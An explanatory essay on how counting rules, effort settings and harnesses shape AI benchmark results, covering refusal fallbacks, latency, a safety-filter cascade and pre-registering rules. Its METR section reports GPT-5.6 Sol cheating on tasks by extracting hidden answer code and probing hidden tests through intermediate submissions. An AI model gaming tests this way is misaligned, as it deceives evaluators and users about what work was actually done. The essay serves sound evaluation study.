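Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, except that it cut the price of cached input (text the model has already processed) by 75%. The cut saved about $1.40 per task, but Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens, so each task still cost 20% more than with Fable 5. Without the cut, each task would have cost about 64% more.

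The 20% increase applies only when both models run at maximum effort. At the xhigh setting, Fable 5.1 cost 13% less than Fable 5 at max and scored three points higher. Raising Fable 5.1 from xhigh to max adds one point and $1.04 per task. Whether Fable 5.1 costs more or less than Fable 5 therefore depends on the settings compared. Buyers should compare the settings they would use, because a vendor or a rival could quote whichever result suits them.

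Comparing scores across versions of the index is misleading because Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests between versions. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, 60 in July and 62 in September. Fable 5.1's score of 66 is four points higher than Fable 5's on the September version, but only about one point higher than Fable 5's June score. Opus 5 scored 61 in July, one point ahead of Fable 5 on the same version, but about four points below Fable 5's June score. Fable 5's cost per task also rose, from $2.75 in July to $3.14 in September.

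Even within one version of an index, a percentage gain is hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, running the whole index in June cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. That is a gain of 3.5 points, which means Fable 5 missed 9% fewer points. A buyer can't tell from either percentage whether the extra successes are worth the money, because that depends on which additional tasks the model completes and what a failure would cost.

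Which model costs less can also depend on the task. Fable 5.1 cost 61% more than Opus 5 on the Intelligence Index, but Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it cost about 21% less on a benchmark of autonomous AI research. The software project Ruby on Rails (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost about 40% less on its own coding tasks, with both models scoring 92%. Both results come from few tasks or few runs, but they give a company good reason to measure costs on its own work.

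### Three ways to count a refusal

When Fable 5's filters flagged a test question, the evaluator had to decide what to do with it. The fallback to Opus 4.8 was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators handled this in different ways:

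- **Count the fallback's answers.** Artificial Analysis did this for its June index, where about 8% of tasks involved a fallback, and Fable 5 came first.
- **Count refusals as failures.** Vals AI, another testing company, published scores on this basis as well as scores that included the fallback's answers.
- **Count only untouched answers.** The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported this separately from a combined score.

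Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index with the fallback's answers and 74.92% without them. On GPQA Diamond, excluding those answers lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists GPQA among the four benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected. A small change in an overall score can therefore hide a very large change that matters to scientists.

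We can also work out roughly what the third rule would have given on GPQA Diamond:

- Removing the fallback's answers cost 37.6 points, so Opus 4.8 must have handled at least 37.6% of the questions.
- Fable 5 correctly answered 55.6% of all the questions itself, so Opus 4.8 can't have handled more than 44.4%.
- Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% (55.6 ÷ 62.4) and 100%.

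The same model could therefore be rated excellent at science or worse than 93 others, depending on how its results were counted. In Vals AI's September results for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, another model helped with 23 of the 267 tasks. Counting those 23 as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, so 16 of them had succeeded. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 86.5% of the 244 tasks it handled alone.

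On Agents' Last Exam, the counting rule changed the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 but not their order. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Its combined score, which includes tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of tasks, and the pass rate where Opus 4.8 took over was 17.6%, which would give a combined score of about 21%.

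A company that plans to use the fallback should count the fallback's answers, along with their cost and delay. If it won't use the fallback, it should count refusals as failures, because its users will get no answer. Counting only untouched answers suits a researcher who wants to know how capable the underlying model is, provided every other model is scored on the same questions. Otherwise a developer could raise a model's score by making it refuse the hard ones.

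Evaluators also need to know when a fallback happened. Claude Code recorded the switch in a log entry, not in the answer, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating is harder to spot in the results than refusal because it can look like success. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

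METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
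|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Under the standard rule, which does not count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and shorter than Claude Mythos's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success would have made Sol's time horizon about 24 times as long.

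Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Excluding these attempts also means assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the remaining ones, but it may have cheated because it couldn't solve them otherwise.

The standard rule seems right for anyone who wants to delegate work, since code written to fool a test won't do the job. For judging how dangerous a model might be, 11.3 hours is better treated as a low estimate, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used longer-term trends and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of others on software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although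 METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

An evaluator also has to choose the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and controls what information it keeps between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on two harnesses. The standard one treats all developers' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

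| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

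The harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. More reasoning also tended to lower the bill, whereas Epoch's results might lead a buyer to expect the opposite. Perhaps this is because a model that plans better needs fewer steps.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, so the comparison mixed results from two different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake in its earlier coverage. On the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that changing the harness to retain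 reasoning and condense conversations tripled the score.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers. The adapter score is more useful to a company that will build on OpenAI's features, but that company should also test rival models with the features their developers provide. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

### How latency figures mislead

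Counting rules affect measured delays as much as they affect scores. In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 requests. It answers 900 easy ones in 10 seconds each and gets 90% right. The other 100 are hard, and if the system finishes them, it takes 60 seconds each and gets half right.

| What happens to the hard requests | Reported accuracy | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Correct answers |
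|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system finishes them | 86% | 15 s | 10 s | 60 s | 860 |
| They time out after 30 seconds and the evaluator drops them | 90% | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 810 |
| They time out after 30 seconds and count as failures | 81% | 12 s | 10 s | 30 s | 810 |
| They fail after a tenth of a second and count as failures | 81% | 9 s | 10 s | 10 s | 810 |

Dropping the timeouts makes the system look faster and more accurate, although its users get 50 fewer correct answers. Instant failures give the lowest mean latency. The median is 10 seconds in every row, so it doesn't show whether a system answers the hard requests or abandons them. Anyone who has to promise users a response time should look at a high percentile of latency across all attempts, including timeouts, alongside the share of requests that got an acceptable answer.

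Test conditions can also distort timings. Kapoor and colleagues don't report latency because they ran so many agents at once that providers' rate limits could have caused delays a normal user wouldn't see. Omitting latency seems better than publishing a figure that reflects the testers' own traffic.

### A fast filter that saved little money

Putting a cheap filter in front of an expensive reviewer could save time and money. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) tested this with JEV, a small model that returns a probability without writing out an answer. JEV released requests it classified as clearly benign and sent the rest to a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for a decision.

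At a threshold of 10%, JEV sent 65.6% of requests to the reviewer. The combined system missed 11.6% of unsafe requests, the same as the reviewer alone. Li first reported a saving of 23.9%, then found that this figure left out the cost of running JEV. With the reviewer's cost for all the requests set at 100, the bill was:

- reviewer, on the requests it still saw: 76.1
- JEV, on every request: 19.6
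- total: 95.7, a saving of 4.3%.

The saving was small because the reviewer cost only about $72 per million requests, and one JEV call cost about a fifth as much as one review. With a more cautious threshold of 5%, the combined system cost 4.7% more than the reviewer alone, because JEV cost more to run than the reviews it avoided. Using human reviewers at a dollar per case would change the result greatly, because JEV's cost of about $14 per million requests would be negligible.

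Speed was the more lasting gain. JEV released 34–41% of requests, depending on the threshold, in about 0.3 seconds. The reviewer took a median of 4.1 seconds per batch of six requests, with a 95th percentile of 33.8 seconds. But requests that still needed review took slightly longer than before because they went through JEV first. If JEV sends 65.6% of requests to the reviewer, the slowest 5% of all requests are the slowest 7.6% of those reviewed, so the longest waits would improve much less than the average.

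The unchanged miss rate is less reliable than it looks, because Li chose the thresholds and measured the misses on the same data. When Li chose the threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half, JEV added at least one miss in 47% of the splits. The test also left out 63 of 603 requests because either the reviewer's output or the reference label was unreadable, and 25 of these were unsafe. If the reviewer's output was unreadable in all 25 cases and a real system released those requests, its miss rate would be about 20% instead of 11.6%.

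### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

Each of these counting rules can be reasonable for somebody, so it is easy to choose one after seeing the results. Suppose two systems are equally good and each of three counting rules is equally likely to favour either one. If the rules are independent, a vendor who tries all three has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of finding at least one that puts its own system first. Real rules tend to favour the same system, so the chance is lower, but still above the 50% for a single rule chosen in advance.

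This can happen even when the vendor is honest. An evaluator who sees a surprisingly low score will naturally look for a problem with the test, and may look less hard when the score is pleasing. METR's 11.3 hours is more credible because METR had a standard rule for cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had chosen among the three figures afterwards, readers couldn't have told whether it preferred the rule or the result.

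An evaluator should therefore write down beforehand how refusals, fallbacks, cheating, timeouts and unreadable outputs will count, which effort setting and harness each model will use, and what the total cost includes. The effort setting should be specified because even Astra's 99.9% is the best of six results with the adapter, although the lowest was 96.7%.

A rule can still turn out to be wrong. Li's first cost total omitted JEV, and keeping that method for consistency would have misled buyers. An evaluator who changes a rule should publish the original figure, the corrected one and the reason for the change, as Li did, so that readers can judge whether the change fixed a mistake or was made to get a better result.
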